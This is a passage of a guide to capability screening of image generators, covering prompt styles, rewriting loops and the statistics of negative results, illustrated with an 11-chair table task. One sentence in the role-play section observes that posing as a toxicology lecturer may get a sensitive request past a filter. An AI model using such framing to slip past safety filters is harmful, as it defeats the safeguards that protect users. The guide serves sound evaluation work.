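Another result in the same paper further weakens the claim in its title. The 15 models averaged 42% in a home scene and 21% in a city scene, and Imagen 3 fell from 58% to 16%. If a task leaves the background open, as the 11-chair table does, the tester can choose a plain room instead of a café on a busy street. This is a change of wording, and it raised scores by about as much as the worst rewording lowered them.

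The models tested in T2ICountBench are also old. Gemini-3-Pro-Image, which came out later in 2025, satisfied 87% of the LogicVal prompts that specify how many objects of a given type a scene contains. Those scenes had three to nine simple shapes, so the figure isn't comparable with T2ICountBench, but it makes the older models a poor guide to how today's tools respond to a split number. T2ICountBench is enough reason for a tester to avoid writing "5 plus 6 chairs", but it doesn't justify leaving step-by-step prompts out of a sweep.

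### Role-play prompts

> You are a furniture photographer with thirty years of experience. Your client will count the chairs. Photograph a round table with exactly 11 chairs, one of them red.

Giving a language model a role makes some kinds of text more likely, and text in the manner of a careful expert may be more accurate. A role could therefore help an image tool that has a language model in front of the generator, if it leads that model to write a more careful description. In a plain generator, "photographer" is just another word in the description, and the tool may well draw a person with a camera next to the table.

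Controlled tests of role-play on image generators are hard to find. *Expertise elevates AI usage* (2025), which compares artists and laypeople, comes close. In one run, GPT-4o was given the role of an expert in visual art and prompting, then wrote prompts for an image model. But the image model itself wasn't given a role, so the run doesn't show what effect that would have. OpenAI's guide doesn't assign the model a role in any of its advice or examples, though it does recommend stating a picture's purpose and audience, such as a diagram for high school students. The absence of roles is weak evidence against an easy gain from role-play, since OpenAI would have had every reason to mention one it knew of.

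The indirect evidence from experiments on language models is discouraging. Zheng, Pei and colleagues, in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* (2024), gave models from four families 162 roles and 2,410 factual questions. The roles generally did not improve accuracy over prompts without one. Picking the best role for each question in hindsight raised accuracy considerably, but the researchers' methods for predicting that role often did no better than random choice.

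Part of that gain is luck, since the best of 162 attempts will usually look good. The models are also old by now, and recalling facts has little to do with arranging chairs. But a tester who tries several prompts and keeps any success is also picking the best role afterwards, so she doesn't have to predict which one will work. Two or three role-play variants are enough, and they make most sense in a mode where a language model reads the prompt.

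A role may also get a sensitive request past a filter, for example if the tester poses as a toxicology lecturer. So if only the role-play variant produces pictures, the tester can't conclude that the role made the generator better at drawing.

### Constraint-heavy prompts

> Scene: one round table in a plain room, seen from above.
> Chairs: exactly 11 (eleven), all of them at the table.
> Colour: exactly one chair is red. The other ten are pale wood.
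> Visibility: every chair is complete, separate from its neighbours and inside the picture.

A list like this specifies details that the minimal prompt leaves open. For example, it rules out a twelfth chair by the wall. It also leaves less for a prompt rewriter to fill in. OpenAI's guide recommends the format for complex requests, with labelled sections for the scene, subject, details and constraints.

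In this prompt, "exactly 11 (eleven)" restates a condition of the task, while "pale wood" and "a plain room" add conditions that the task doesn't have. A prompt restates the whole task if it allows every picture that meets the criterion and no others. If it allows only some of those pictures, it is narrower than the task, but a tool that follows it will still succeed. If it allows any picture that doesn't meet the criterion, a tool can follow it perfectly and fail, so the tester should rewrite it.

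LogicVal offers evidence about restating because it words each prompt in both a short form and a long form that spells out the logic, such as exactly which objects "every" covers. On 355 single-constraint specifications, Sam Abraham and colleagues found that the long form raised GPT-Image-2's success rate only from 0.58 to 0.61 and hardly changed the other three models' results. With one image per prompt, chance alone could easily produce a three-point difference in a sample this size. The result fits the idea that these models mostly interpreted the short form correctly but failed to draw what it described.

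Adding constraints had a much larger effect. Gemini-3-Pro-Image satisfied 0.85 of the specifications with one constraint, 0.48 of those with three and 0.20 of those with six. GPT-Image-2 went from 0.58 to 0.20 to zero. Some of this fall is simple arithmetic. If a model meets each constraint with probability p, independently of the others, it meets all m of them with probability

P(all m) = p^m

With p = 0.85, this gives 0.61 for three constraints and 0.38 for six. Gemini's results are lower, so the constraints may have interfered with one another. But each of these levels had only 25 specifications, so an observed rate of 0.20 is compatible with a true rate from about 0.09 to 0.39. The researchers also ran both models at low-cost settings, which may have lowered all of these figures.

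LogicVal doesn't show that adding "pale wood" to the chair prompt will halve its success rate, because every constraint added in LogicVal was part of the criterion and so was a new way to fail. A tester who adds "pale wood" as a helpful detail doesn't count dark wood as a failure. She wants to know whether the extra words make the tool more or less likely to get the eleven chairs right, which she can't learn from LogicVal.

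Zhang and colleagues' results on real image models have the same limitation. They gave six models prompts that ranged from a word or two to long, dense descriptions. An automatic judge turned each prompt into small questions and checked the picture against them. In every case they examined, the share of details that the picture got right fell as the prompts became more complex. But the judge scored each picture against its own prompt, so pictures made from longer prompts were checked against more and harder questions. Even real photographs matched their captions less well as the captions became more detailed, because of how the researchers had paired them. The study is good evidence that a tool will ignore some of a long prompt, but it doesn't show that a particular condition, such as the number of chairs, is more likely to be one of the parts it ignores.

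*Diversifying Long Prompt Image Generation through Structured Prompt Embedding Space Sampling* (2025), by contrast, reports that pictures kept matching their prompts as the prompts grew more complex. Both papers find that longer prompts make the pictures from different seeds more alike, though in Zhang and colleagues' tests this effect levelled off for most models at around 30 words. This matters in a screening because if a long prompt leads the tool to one layout with ten chairs, the next twenty seeds may repeat the same mistake. She will usually learn more by spreading those twenty images over several long prompts.

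*AMVICC* (Basappa, Goel and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of simple visual tasks, includes a smaller rewording experiment that is easy to overread. The team had GPT-5 reword 40 prompts for DALL-E 3 by adding context clues, then scored the images in pairs, counting a pair only if both images were right. Half of the prompts named a specific feature that the picture had to show. On these, DALL-E 3 had already scored 100% in five of the six categories, so rewording could not improve those scores. One of the five then dropped to 75%, which could be a single pair out of four. When the team repeated the original prompts three times, the overall score for such pairs was 80%, 70% and 80%, also a difference of about one pair.

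Basappa and colleagues conclude that more targeted language doesn't improve accuracy. But their trial could have shown an improvement in only one category, writing text in the picture, where the score was zero before and after. So the trial provides one small negative result about text, from a model that is now several generations old, and almost no evidence about the other categories.

### Building a varied set

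The evidence doesn't favour any style strongly enough to justify leaving out the others. Testers should write several variants in each style, because a single variant can fail for reasons unrelated to its style. If "5 plus 6 chairs", from one of the four templates in T2ICountBench, had been a tester's only step-by-step prompt, they would have judged the whole style by one awkward phrase.

Useful variants describe the scene differently. For the 11-chair table, she can change how the prompt fixes the number (a numeral, a word, hours on a clock), the viewpoint, the position of the red chair, and whether the picture is a photograph, a drawing or a floor plan. She can also mention the red chair at the start of the prompt, in case the encoder cuts off the end or gives little weight to it. Swapping "exactly" for "precisely" hardly counts as a new variant. Some variants should differ from the minimal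 prompt in only one respect, so that if one works, she can tell why. Others can change everything at once to try a wider range of descriptions.

Most of the variants should describe what is in the picture, not what is missing from it. When *DIMCIM* (2025) prompted models for a suitcase without wheels or an elephant with no tusks, they drew the wheels and tusks in most images. Basappa and colleagues saw similar trouble with "no" and "without" in all three of their image models. The instructions to GPT-4o in *Expertise elevates AI usage* warn that a request for no elephants makes elephants more likely. For example, "The other ten chairs are not red" puts "red" next to chairs that should be another colour, while "The other ten chairs are pale wood" avoids this. The second wording is narrower than the task, but the judge still accepts any colour except red.

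Newer tools seem to handle negation better. Gemini-3-Pro-Image met 91% to 98% of LogicVal's constraints on single objects, which include conditions such as "no object is a sphere". OpenAI advises users to state exclusions, and many of the sample prompts in its guide end with a phrase such as "no watermarks". One or two negative variants are therefore worth including in the set, especially for a recent tool.

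Using other languages is an easy way to vary prompts that testers often overlook. Seven of the 15 models in T2ICountBench come from Chinese companies, but the prompts that Guo and colleagues print are in English. A model trained mainly on Chinese captions may connect a number with a set of objects more reliably in Chinese. A tester can start with the language that the developer's users are most likely to write in. If the tool has a rewriter, it may translate everything into English first, which the tester can see in the rewritten prompt it returns. She also needs a fluent reader to check the translation, because an ordinary dictionary translation of "chairs" can mean armchairs or stools.

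A language model can write dozens of paraphrases in a minute, and *Improving Text-to-Image Consistency via Automatic Prompt Optimization* (2024) uses such paraphrases as the baseline for a more elaborate search. But the paraphrases need checking. *Fine-T2I* (2026), which describes a large dataset for training image models, reports severe redundancy among its automatically generated prompts. It also warns that a generated prompt may omit something the instructions requested, for instance when they call for both a very short prompt and a long piece of text inside the picture. A paraphrase of the chair prompt could similarly lose the word "exactly" or the red chair, and every image from it would then count as a failure of the tool.

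The tester should therefore compare every variant with the written criterion before she makes any images.

| Possible variant | What it describes | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven chairs stand around a round table. One is red and ten are pale wood. | A narrower version of the task | Keep |
| *Ein runder Tisch mit genau elf Stühlen, einer davon rot.* | The same task in German | Keep |
| A round table with 5 plus 6 chairs, one of them red. | The same task, with the total hidden in a sum | State the total |
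| A round table set for eleven guests, with a red seat for the host. | Perhaps a red cushion on a wooden chair, which the criterion rejects | Write "red chair" |
| A cheerful dinner party at a big round table with a red chair. | Any number of chairs | Discard |

People who know the task tend to read the missing parts into a prompt. A safer check is to give each variant to someone who has never seen the original and ask them to list everything the picture must contain. If the list doesn't include eleven chairs, the variant is faulty. If a variant is a translation, a second fluent speaker can translate it back without seeing the English. A language model can do the first round of these checks, and a short script can confirm that "11" or "eleven" appears in every English variant.

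If the tool returns its revised prompt, the same comparison is worth repeating on that text after the first image. If "exactly 11 chairs" has become "about a dozen chairs", the tester should record that variant separately from those that reached the generator intact.

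## Comparing prompts and searching for better ones

A tester with a set of checked variants can find out whether wording makes a difference and can also search for a single prompt that works. These tasks need different methods, because a comparison treats all variants equally while a search keeps returning to those that did well. People often report the best score from a search as though it came from a comparison, which makes the winning prompt look better than it is.

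### Setting up a comparison

Suppose she has five variants in each of the four styles and makes 20 images from each variant. With only one image each, differences between variants would mostly reflect the random seed. The 400 images cost $2.40 at GPT Image 2's low-quality price of $0.006 per image.

If the tool accepts a seed, the tester should use the same 20 seeds for every variant, so that no variant gets easier starting layouts by luck. *Inference-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models via Progressive Seed Pruning* (2026) applies this idea to rewrites. ChatGPT 5.2 writes several versions of a prompt, and a program picks among them at one fixed seed. One seed is enough for finding a single good picture, but measuring how well a prompt works requires many, because the winner at one seed may lose at another.

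She should also shuffle all 400 requests before sending them. If she ran the minimal prompts on Monday and the step-by-step prompts on Tuesday, and the developer updated the tool overnight, she would be comparing two versions of the tool. In a chat product, she should start a new conversation for each request so the tool can't build on the previous picture.

For every request, she logs the exact prompt, seed, settings, model version, date, time, and outcome, along with the rewritten prompt if the tool returns it.

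### How certain is a nine-point difference?

Here are invented results for two of the styles.

| Style | Successes out of 20 for each of five variants (invented) | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 0, 1, 1, 4, 6 | 12 of 100 |
| Step-by-step | 1, 2, 4, 5, 9 | 21 of 100 |

The step-by-step prompts are ahead by 9 percentage points. To see how much of this could be chance, she calculates the standard error, which is roughly how much the difference would vary if she repeated the test. For success rates p₁ and p₂ from n₁ and n₂ independent images,

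SE = √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

The minimal prompts succeeded in 12% of 100 images and the step-by-step prompts in 21% of another 100, a difference of 9 points with a standard error of 5.2 points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, from about −1 to 19 points. The step-by-step prompts may therefore be much better than the minimal ones, or no better.

Even this interval is too narrow, because the formula assumes 100 independent images per style. The images came from only five variants, and images from the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together. The within-variant correlation, ρ, measures this tendency. It is 0 if all variants are equally good, and 1 if each variant either always succeeds or always fails. In these results it is about 0.1. With m images per variant, the variance (the square of the standard error) grows by a factor called the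 design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ = 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9

The standard error grows by a factor of √2.9, to 8.9 points, and the interval becomes about −8 to 26. Each set of 100 images provides only about as much information as 34 independent images. Five variants are also very few for estimating how much variants differ. The usual correction is to multiply the standard error by 2.3 instead of 1.96, which widens the interval to about −11 to 29.

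When the average success rate is 12%, even a correlation of 0.1 means that the variants' true success rates have a standard deviation of about 10 points, so some prompts are nearly useless while others work a quarter of the time.

Even an unlimited number of images from the same ten prompts would only shrink the margin from 17 points to about 14, because she would know exactly how those prompts perform but still have only five examples of each style. If she spreads each style's 100 images over 20 variants, with five images per variant, the design effect falls to 1.4 and the margin to about 12 points. This requires writing 15 more sentences per style, which is an hour's work.

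She doesn't need the design effect if her claim is only that one particular step-by-step prompt beats one particular minimal prompt. Shared seeds are especially useful here. Suppose both prompts run on the same 100 seeds and succeed on 21 and 12 of them, including 7 seeds on which both succeed (invented figures again). The step-by-step prompt alone succeeds on b = 14 seeds and the minimal prompt alone on c = 5. The standard error is then

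SE = √[b + c − (b − c)²/n] / n = √(19 − 0.81) / 100 = 0.043

The interval runs from about 1 to 17 points, which just excludes zero. Two very different prompts may produce unrelated layouts from the same seed, in which case sharing seeds barely helps her.

The judge's mistakes affect the comparison too. If its sensitivity and specificity are the same for both styles, subtracting one observed success rate from the other gives

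observed difference = true difference × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the invented judge with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, the factor is 0.75, so a true difference of 12 points would look like 9. This assumes the judge's error rates are the same for both prompt styles. If they aren't, the judge can produce a difference where none exists. For example, if only the step-by-step prompts ask for a view from above, the judge may count chairs more accurately in those images. She should therefore check the judge on labelled images from both styles.

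She would need about 260 independent images per style to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of this size. That is rarely worth the effort in a screening, because if one variant clearly works, it hardly matters which style is better on average.

### The luckiest of twenty variants

The best step-by-step variant in the invented results succeeded 9 times out of 20, but its true success rate is probably lower than 45%. The tester noticed this variant because its score was high, and high scores are usually partly luck.

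Suppose that 20 variants all have a true success rate of 10%, and she makes ten images from each. The chance that a given variant shows at least three successes is

1 − P(0) − P(1) − P(2) = 1 − 0.349 − 0.387 − 0.194 = 0.070

The chance that at least one of the 20 does so is

1 − (1 − 0.070)²⁰ ≈ 0.77

So she would have about a 75% chance of finding a variant that seems to work at least 30% of the time, even though all of them are equally good. On average, the best of the 20 would show three successes, three times as many as expected from its true rate.

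The remedy is to retest the winning prompt on images generated with new seeds, and to count only those images. Fifty are enough to tell a true success rate of 10% from one of 30%. Before she starts, she can set the bar at ten successes, which a prompt with a true rate of 10% would reach about 2% of the time and a prompt with a true rate of 30% about 96% of the time. If she retests the best three variants instead of one, a lucky pass becomes more likely, so the bar should be a little higher.

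Although luck distorts the success rate, the three confirmed pictures still disprove the claim that no prompt works. She can use the retest to find out whether this prompt works reliably.

An automatic judge makes the problem worse, because the winner may be the prompt that best exploits the judge's mistakes. Kim, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Prompt Design for Inference-time Scaling in Text-to-Visual Generation*, measured this effect in selecting images. They generated 20 images with FLUX.1-dev for each of 320 prompts and kept the one that an automatic judge scored highest. That judge's average score rose from 0.718 to 0.783, while the average from a second automatic judge, not used for selection, barely changed, from 0.681 to 0.682. When a language model had expanded the prompts first, the second judge's score did rise, from 0.695 to 0.710. Selection can therefore bring real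 improvement, but the score used for selecting can't show how much. The retest should use a different judge, which can be a person if there are only a few dozen images.

### Letting a program rewrite the prompt

A program can take over the search by repeating four steps:

1. Generate one or more images from the current prompt.
2. Have a judge score them against the criterion.
3. Turn the failures into feedback, such as "there are only ten chairs".
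4. Give the prompt and the feedback to a language model, which writes a new prompt.

The program stops when it reaches the target or the budget runs out. It needs no access to the generator's internals, so it also works with commercial tools. *GenPilot* (2025) describes the task as searching for the best prompt, whereas earlier methods kept the prompt fixed and searched through random starting points.

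Some newer programs combine several kinds of search. *RAISE* (2026) tries rewritten prompts, new seeds and edits to finished pictures in parallel, and puts more effort into requests with more unmet requirements. This suits someone who just wants the picture, but it makes a screening result harder to interpret. If an edit added the eleventh chair, the tester has shown that some input works, but not that a prompt alone does. She can switch off editing or log successes from edits separately.

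In any such loop, the judge has to compare every image with the original criterion. If it compares them with the latest prompt instead, the language model can raise the score by making the request easier, for example by changing "exactly 11 chairs" to "many chairs".

### A search across 2,100 tasks

*ConceptMix++* (Gan, Tinaz and colleagues, 2025) used such a loop to measure how far fixed prompts underestimate image generators. It tested DALL-E 3, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and Playground v2.5 on tasks from the existing ConceptMix benchmark. Each task combines concepts from eight categories: colour, number, object, shape, size, spatial position, style and texture. A task at level k has k + 1 criteria, and an image succeeds only if GPT-4o judges that it meets every one. There were 300 tasks at each of seven levels.

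One task was to generate an image of four black cows with a glass texture and a tiny rose. The first image showed three cows with reflections and a rose almost as tall as the cows, so it failed three of the six criteria. GPT-4o explained each failure in a sentence and wrote a new prompt. After five rounds, the prompt specified "exactly four cows", described how light passes through glass, ruled out reflections and silhouettes, and required a rose much smaller than the cows. The new image met all six criteria.

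A strict yes-or-no score would give the program little to work with, because a picture that fails one criterion gets the same zero as a picture that fails all six. During the search, Gan and colleagues therefore multiplied the probabilities that GPT-4o gave to "yes":

search score = P(yes to criterion 1) × P(yes to criterion 2) × … × P(yes to criterion k + 1)

The program scored the original prompt and five rewrites on one image each. GPT-4o based each rewrite on the best prompt so far, and also saw the earlier prompts with their scores and feedback. A single image is a poor test of a prompt, so luck must often have determined which prompt counted as best. But the team made five fresh images per prompt for the final comparison, which keeps this luck from inflating the reported gains.

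The table gives the results at three of the seven levels. The average is the share of single images that succeeded, and best-of-5 is the share of tasks with at least one success in five images.

| Model | Level | Average, original → rewritten | Best-of-5, original → rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3 | 1 | 0.824 → 0.882 | 0.945 → 0.996 |
| DALL-E 3 | 4 | 0.292 → 0.415 | 0.537 → 0.761 |
| DALL-E 3 | 7 | 0.085 → 0.127 | 0.191 → 0.364 |
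| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 1 | 0.736 → 0.877 | 0.913 → 0.973 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 4 | 0.226 → 0.356 | 0.483 → 0.678 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 7 | 0.067 → 0.123 | 0.201 → 0.298 |
| Playground v2.5 | 1 | 0.732 → 0.831 | 0.856 → 0.936 |
| Playground v2.5 | 4 | 0.117 → 0.199 | 0.233 → 0.373 |
| Playground v2.5 | 7 | 0.003 → 0.019 | 0.014 → 0.057 |

Rewriting prompts helped every model at every level. Gan and colleagues report gains of up to about 20 points on both measures, but that overstates the gain in the average, which was at most 16 points, for Stable Diffusion 3.5 at level 3. Only best-of-5 scores rose by 20 points or more.

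They also say that the gains taper off at the highest levels, probably because the models reach the limit of their capacity. The gains do taper off in percentage points, but in relative terms DALL-E 3's average rose by 7% at level 1, 42% at level 4 and 49% at level 7, and Playground's rose about sixfold at level 7. The ratio matters more to someone looking for a rare success, because it determines how many images she has to make before she sees one.

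At level 4, five tries of DALL-E 3's original prompt (0.537) beat one try of the rewritten prompt (0.415). A tester with a reliable judge and cheap images could therefore do better by repeating the original prompt than by rewriting it and trying once. The five tries solved 54% of the tasks. They would have solved 82% if every task had the same 29.2% chance on every try, but the successes were concentrated on the easier tasks.

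The search also used six more images per task than the baseline. To control for this, Gan and colleagues gave both methods five images, either five from the original prompt or one from it and one from each of four successive rewrites. On these tasks, rewriting the prompt worked better than repeating it at every level for all three models.

Rewriting the prompts improved some categories more than others. Shape improved most for DALL-E 3, by 11.5 points on average, and texture improved most for Playground, by 11.9. For Stable Diffusion, spatial position and size each improved by more than 12 points. Objects improved by only 1 to 3 points, mainly because the original prompts already did well on them. Number also improved little, and its scores were still low after rewriting.

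Gan and colleagues suggest that there is little room to reword a number. This may be too pessimistic for the 11-chair table. In the cow example, the loop's prompts included "exactly four" and ruled out reflections, but they never specified where each cow should stand. A loop that only states the number more firmly doesn't test a prompt that assigns each chair a position on a clock face.

More rounds didn't reliably produce better prompts. In a test on DALL-E 3 at level 4 with up to 15 rounds, five rounds did about as well as any larger number. Later rounds may fit the prompt to one lucky image, as happens when a tester picks the best of twenty variants.

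The biggest weakness is that GPT-4o wrote the original prompts, scored the images during the search, rewrote the prompts and graded the final images, so the search may have found prompts whose images GPT-4o in particular scores highly. The team repeated the search at level 4 using another vision-language model, InternVL3-8B, for the scores and feedback. The final averages were 0.386 instead of 0.419 for DALL-E 3, 0.358 instead of 0.354 for Stable Diffusion and 0.197 instead of 0.199 for Playground. Most of the gain therefore didn't depend on GPT-4o's feedback. But GPT-4o still graded the final images, so this check doesn't test whether people would have passed them. *From Structural Feedback to Prompt Policies* (2026), on training a prompt editor, sensibly uses a separate model, Gemini-VQA, to assess the images.

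### Better wording or just another attempt

A loop that rewrites prompts after failures looks more effective than it is, because some of the failures were bad luck and a second image from the same prompt would have succeeded. A fair test has to subtract these successes from the loop's gains.

*VisualPrompter* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a control that separates the effect of rewriting a prompt from the effect of generating another picture. The paper's program breaks a prompt into small facts, such as "there is a man" and "the man is old", and a vision-language model checks which of them are missing from the picture. A language model adds detail to the missing facts only, then writes a new prompt from the whole list. With Stable Diffusion 2.1, this raised the share of facts shown correctly from 72.1% to 77.0%. Regenerating the faulty pictures with the prompt unchanged raised it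 to 73.8%, so about a third of the improvement came from trying again.

Careless rewriting made results worse. The score fell to 67.8% when a language model rewrote every prompt without seeing what was wrong. With feedback about the failures, the score reached 73.0%, still slightly worse than trying again with the old prompt. Three older rewriting programs also lowered the average score across four generators and two benchmarks, from 78.4% to between 53.5% and 76.2%. The worst of them, BeautifulPrompt, often left out important parts of the request, so a tester who used it and saw only failures would have learned very little about the generator.

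Wu and colleagues used the same family of vision-language models for feedback and for the final score, though ten human annotators also generally preferred the new pictures. Another of their measures compares each picture with the rewritten prompt instead of the original. This measure is poor evidence of success because a program can score well on it while drifting from what the user asked for.

Kim and colleagues also tested a rewriting loop with the same budget of 20 images. Their program made ten images, picked out the best and listed the parts of the request that were missing from more than half of them. It then rewrote the prompt to stress those parts and made ten more images from the best-scoring seeds. The results scored 0.854 on the judge used for selection, compared with 0.783 for the best of 20 images from the old prompt. On a judge that played no part in selection, they scored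 0.707, compared with 0.682. This second gain confirms that rewriting helped, though the scores come from programs and don't count the images that met the whole request.

Their main idea is that a program should correct the failures that many images share, instead of reacting to each image separately. For still images, this made no real difference (0.854 against 0.853). For video, though, reacting to each clip separately gave a lower score than not rewriting the prompt. A tester who rewrites prompts by hand can still use the idea. If nine of ten images show a table with ten chairs and one shows a table with a stool, she should work on the number of chairs first.

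### Rewriting for the models of 2026

DALL-E 3 and the other generators in these experiments are old. Hu and colleagues tested a newer one, OpenAI's GPT-Image-2.5. They had a language model rewrite their very hard prompts once, without feedback from any image, and then gave the rewritten prompts to the image model.

Rewriting the prompts with GPT-5.6 Sol raised the share of scored tasks that met every hard condition from 14.9% to 33.0%. Using PromptEnhancer-32B, a model made for rewriting prompts, left the share almost unchanged at 15.1%. A tester who had tried only PromptEnhancer could have wrongly concluded that rewording doesn't help GPT-Image-2.5.

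| Kind of task | Original prompt | Rewritten by GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Latent computation | 6.5% | 55.8% |
| Text in the picture | 30.4% | 62.2% |
| Physical consistency | 8.1% | 25.0% |
| Quantity and precision | 13.2% | 24.3% |
| Spatial and 3D reasoning | 18.4% | 12.5% |

The gain in latent computation is so large because these prompts contain a problem that must be solved before drawing, such as 23 dice whose faces add up to 131. GPT-5.6 Sol can work out a number for each die and put it into the prompt, so the image model only has to draw the answer. The language model has much of this ability itself, since it scored 37.5% overall when it wrote code to draw the pictures instead of using the image model.

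Whether such a success counts as the image tool's own depends on the purpose of the screening. A user can easily have a chatbot rewrite a request before sending it to an image generator, so a screening for harmful uses should count the success. The verdict should then name the chatbot, because the result applies to the two models together.

The gain in quantity is encouraging for the 11-chair table, but it is less certain than the overall gain. The 801 prompts are divided among nine kinds of task, so each kind has about 90 on average. For samples of that size, treated as independent, the 95% interval for the 11-point gain is about 0 to 22 points. The apparent loss in spatial reasoning could easily be due to chance. Hu and colleagues also leave out tasks whose pictures their judge can't read, so the two columns may not cover exactly the same tasks.

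### Prompts that suit one model and not another

Rewriting the prompts also moved GPT-Image-2.5 from well behind Nano Banana Pro, which scored 23.9%, to well ahead of it. GPT-5.6 Sol didn't rewrite the prompts for Nano Banana Pro, so this doesn't show which tool is better, but it does show that a ranking can depend heavily on which tool is given better prompts.

Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) measured a similar effect in people in *As Generative Models Improve, People Adapt Their Prompts*. They recruited 1,893 participants online and asked each to reproduce a target picture in at least ten attempts. They randomly assigned each participant to DALL-E 2, DALL-E 3, or DALL-E 3 with a hidden prompt rewriter, without telling them which. They then made ten new images from every prompt and measured how close these came to the target using CLIP, a model that gives similar pictures similar numerical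 summaries.

Participants using DALL-E 3 produced images that were closer to the target by 0.0164 on this scale, or 0.19 standard deviations. Their prompts were also 24% longer, with more description and no sign of padding. To separate the effect of the model from the effect of the prompts, the researchers ran each group's prompts through both models.

- The DALL-E 2 group's prompts improved by 0.0084 when they went to DALL-E 3. This is the effect of the model alone, and it accounts for 51% of the gain.
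- On DALL-E 3, the DALL-E 3 group's prompts did better than the DALL-E 2 group's by another 0.0079, or 48% of the gain.
- On DALL-E 2, the two groups' prompts did about equally well. The difference was 0.0020, well within chance.

The extra description improved results only on the model that could draw the added details. Screening a new tool with prompts written for an old one can therefore understate the improvement. In this experiment, the old prompts would have revealed only about half of it. However, the task was to match a picture as closely as possible, and a small gain in similarity doesn't translate into a success rate for drawing eleven chairs.

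The hidden rewriter reduced the gain from DALL-E 3 by 58%, with a 95% interval from 40% to 76%. Participants with the rewriter did worse than the DALL-E 2 group's prompts did when given to DALL-E 3 without rewriting. A participant who carefully described the target got an image based on the rewriter's description instead. The true reduction may have been larger, because Jahani and colleagues couldn't switch the rewriter off completely in the group that was supposed to be without it. This doesn't show that all rewriting is harmful, because Hu and colleagues' prompts contained problems for GPT-5.6 Sol to solve, while the participants' prompts often only needed to be drawn faithfully.

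*Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026), a report on an openly published image model, concludes from this kind of failure that a rewriter should translate a prompt rather than enhance it, and should leave a clear prompt essentially unchanged. It also argues that different models need different rewriters. Developers train their models on captions in different styles and tune them towards different tastes, such as photographs or illustrations. A rewriter that suits one model may therefore produce text that another handles badly, and giving two models the same prompt is often unfair.

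The argument is plausible, and the result from DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3 fits it, but the evidence from Gan and colleagues is more mixed. Prompts their loop wrote for Stable Diffusion 3.5 gave DALL-E 3 about 85% of the gain it got from prompts written for it. DALL-E 3's prompts transferred less well to Stable Diffusion, though the results were still close to those from Stable Diffusion's own prompts. Much of what makes a prompt good seems to be shared across models, and a smaller part is specific to each. *Boogu-Image-0.1* doesn't strictly follow its own advice either, since it used the same prompts for all nine systems in its ranking by human votes.

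Partial transfer is useful in a screening because the tester can develop prompts cheaply on an open model that accepts seeds, then try the best ones on the commercial tool. This saves money if the prompts work there. If they fail, she still has to search on the commercial tool itself, because they may only suit the model she wrote them for.

To compare two tools, she can test both with the same set of variants, then run a separate search on each with the same limit, say 200 images, and retest each winning prompt. The shared variants show how the tools respond to the same words, while the searches show what each tool can produce when someone works to find a better prompt. The search results matter more if she is deciding whether either tool needs a safeguard.

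## How many prompts and images a negative result needs

One working prompt shows that the tool can do the task, but if every image fails, how much that rules out depends on how many images the tester made and how many different prompts she used. Most testers underestimate how much the number of prompts matters.

### One prompt and no successes

Suppose a prompt has a true success rate of p and each image is an independent try. The chance that n images all fail is

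P(all fail) = (1 − p)ⁿ

The higher p is, the less likely a long run of failures becomes. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to exactly 5%. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and solving for p gives

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call the approximation the rule of three. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| Images, all failures | Upper limit | 3/n |
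|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% |
| 59 | 5.0% | 5.1% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 1.0% |

If a generator fails all ten attempts at the plain request for a table with 11 chairs, its success rate on that request could still be one in four. Ruling out a rate above 5% with 95% confidence takes 59 failures and no successes, and ruling out a rate above 1% takes 299.

The 95% means that if the true rate is above the limit, at least 95% of such tests will produce at least one success. It doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the rate is below the limit, because that chance also depends on how capable the tool seemed before the test.

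The tester can look at the images as they arrive and stop whenever she likes, as long as she counts every image. Stopping this way would inflate the errors with most statistics, but not with this limit. She can report too low a limit only after an unbroken run of failures long enough to push the limit below the true rate, and a run that long has at most a 5% chance of occurring, whatever her reason for stopping.

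### Why the limit covers only that prompt

Watts and Cui (2026), in *Rephrase Before You Act*, tested how much wording affects vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. In simulation, the model π0.5 succeeded in all 50 runs with the instruction "fire up the stove" and in 3 of 50 with "turn on the stove".

A tester who tried only "turn on the stove" ten times would have seen only failures more than half the time. More runs of that instruction wouldn't have solved the problem. In another pair, "switch on the stove" always worked, while "switch on the hot plate" worked once in 50 runs. That result gives an upper limit of about 9% on the success rate for the hot-plate instruction, but it is a very poor guide to what the robot can do.

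These are extreme cases from a large search. A language model proposed pairs of phrases after seeing earlier scores, and Watts and Cui tested 426 pairs for π0.5 without correcting for the number of comparisons. They estimate that chance alone would make about 21 of them look significant. Some of the smaller differences may be luck, but a gap of 94 points with 50 runs per phrase is far too large to be luck.

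Wording also mattered much more on some tasks than on others. On tasks from the model's final stage of training, 44% of the pairs showed a significant difference of at least 18 points, compared with only 5% on other tasks, about what chance would produce. Watts and Cui suspect that the model responds to language only where training has taught it to. But even on those other tasks, searching for the best phrase raised the average success rate from 52% to 66%.

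Training on varied phrasings didn't remove the problem for π0, an older model. It succeeded 69% of the time when told "purple eggplant goes on the sponge" but 8% of the time without the word "purple". Changing "Pepsi" to "pepsi" raised the success rate by 44 points. If image tools were this sensitive, even swapping "exactly" for "precisely" could matter, so a sweep may as well include a few nearly identical prompts.

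The wording also changed the conclusion about what π0 could do. With the standard instructions, it did 21 points worse on tasks whose objects were never named in its training language. With the best phrase for each task, the gap shrank to 3 points. Watts and Cui chose each phrase on 18 layouts of the scene and then retested it, including on six layouts not used to choose it, so phrases that scored well by chance don't explain the result. They don't know what causes the sensitivity to wording, and findings about robots may not apply to image generators, but the same statistical problem arises in testing both.

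### Counting prompts as well as images

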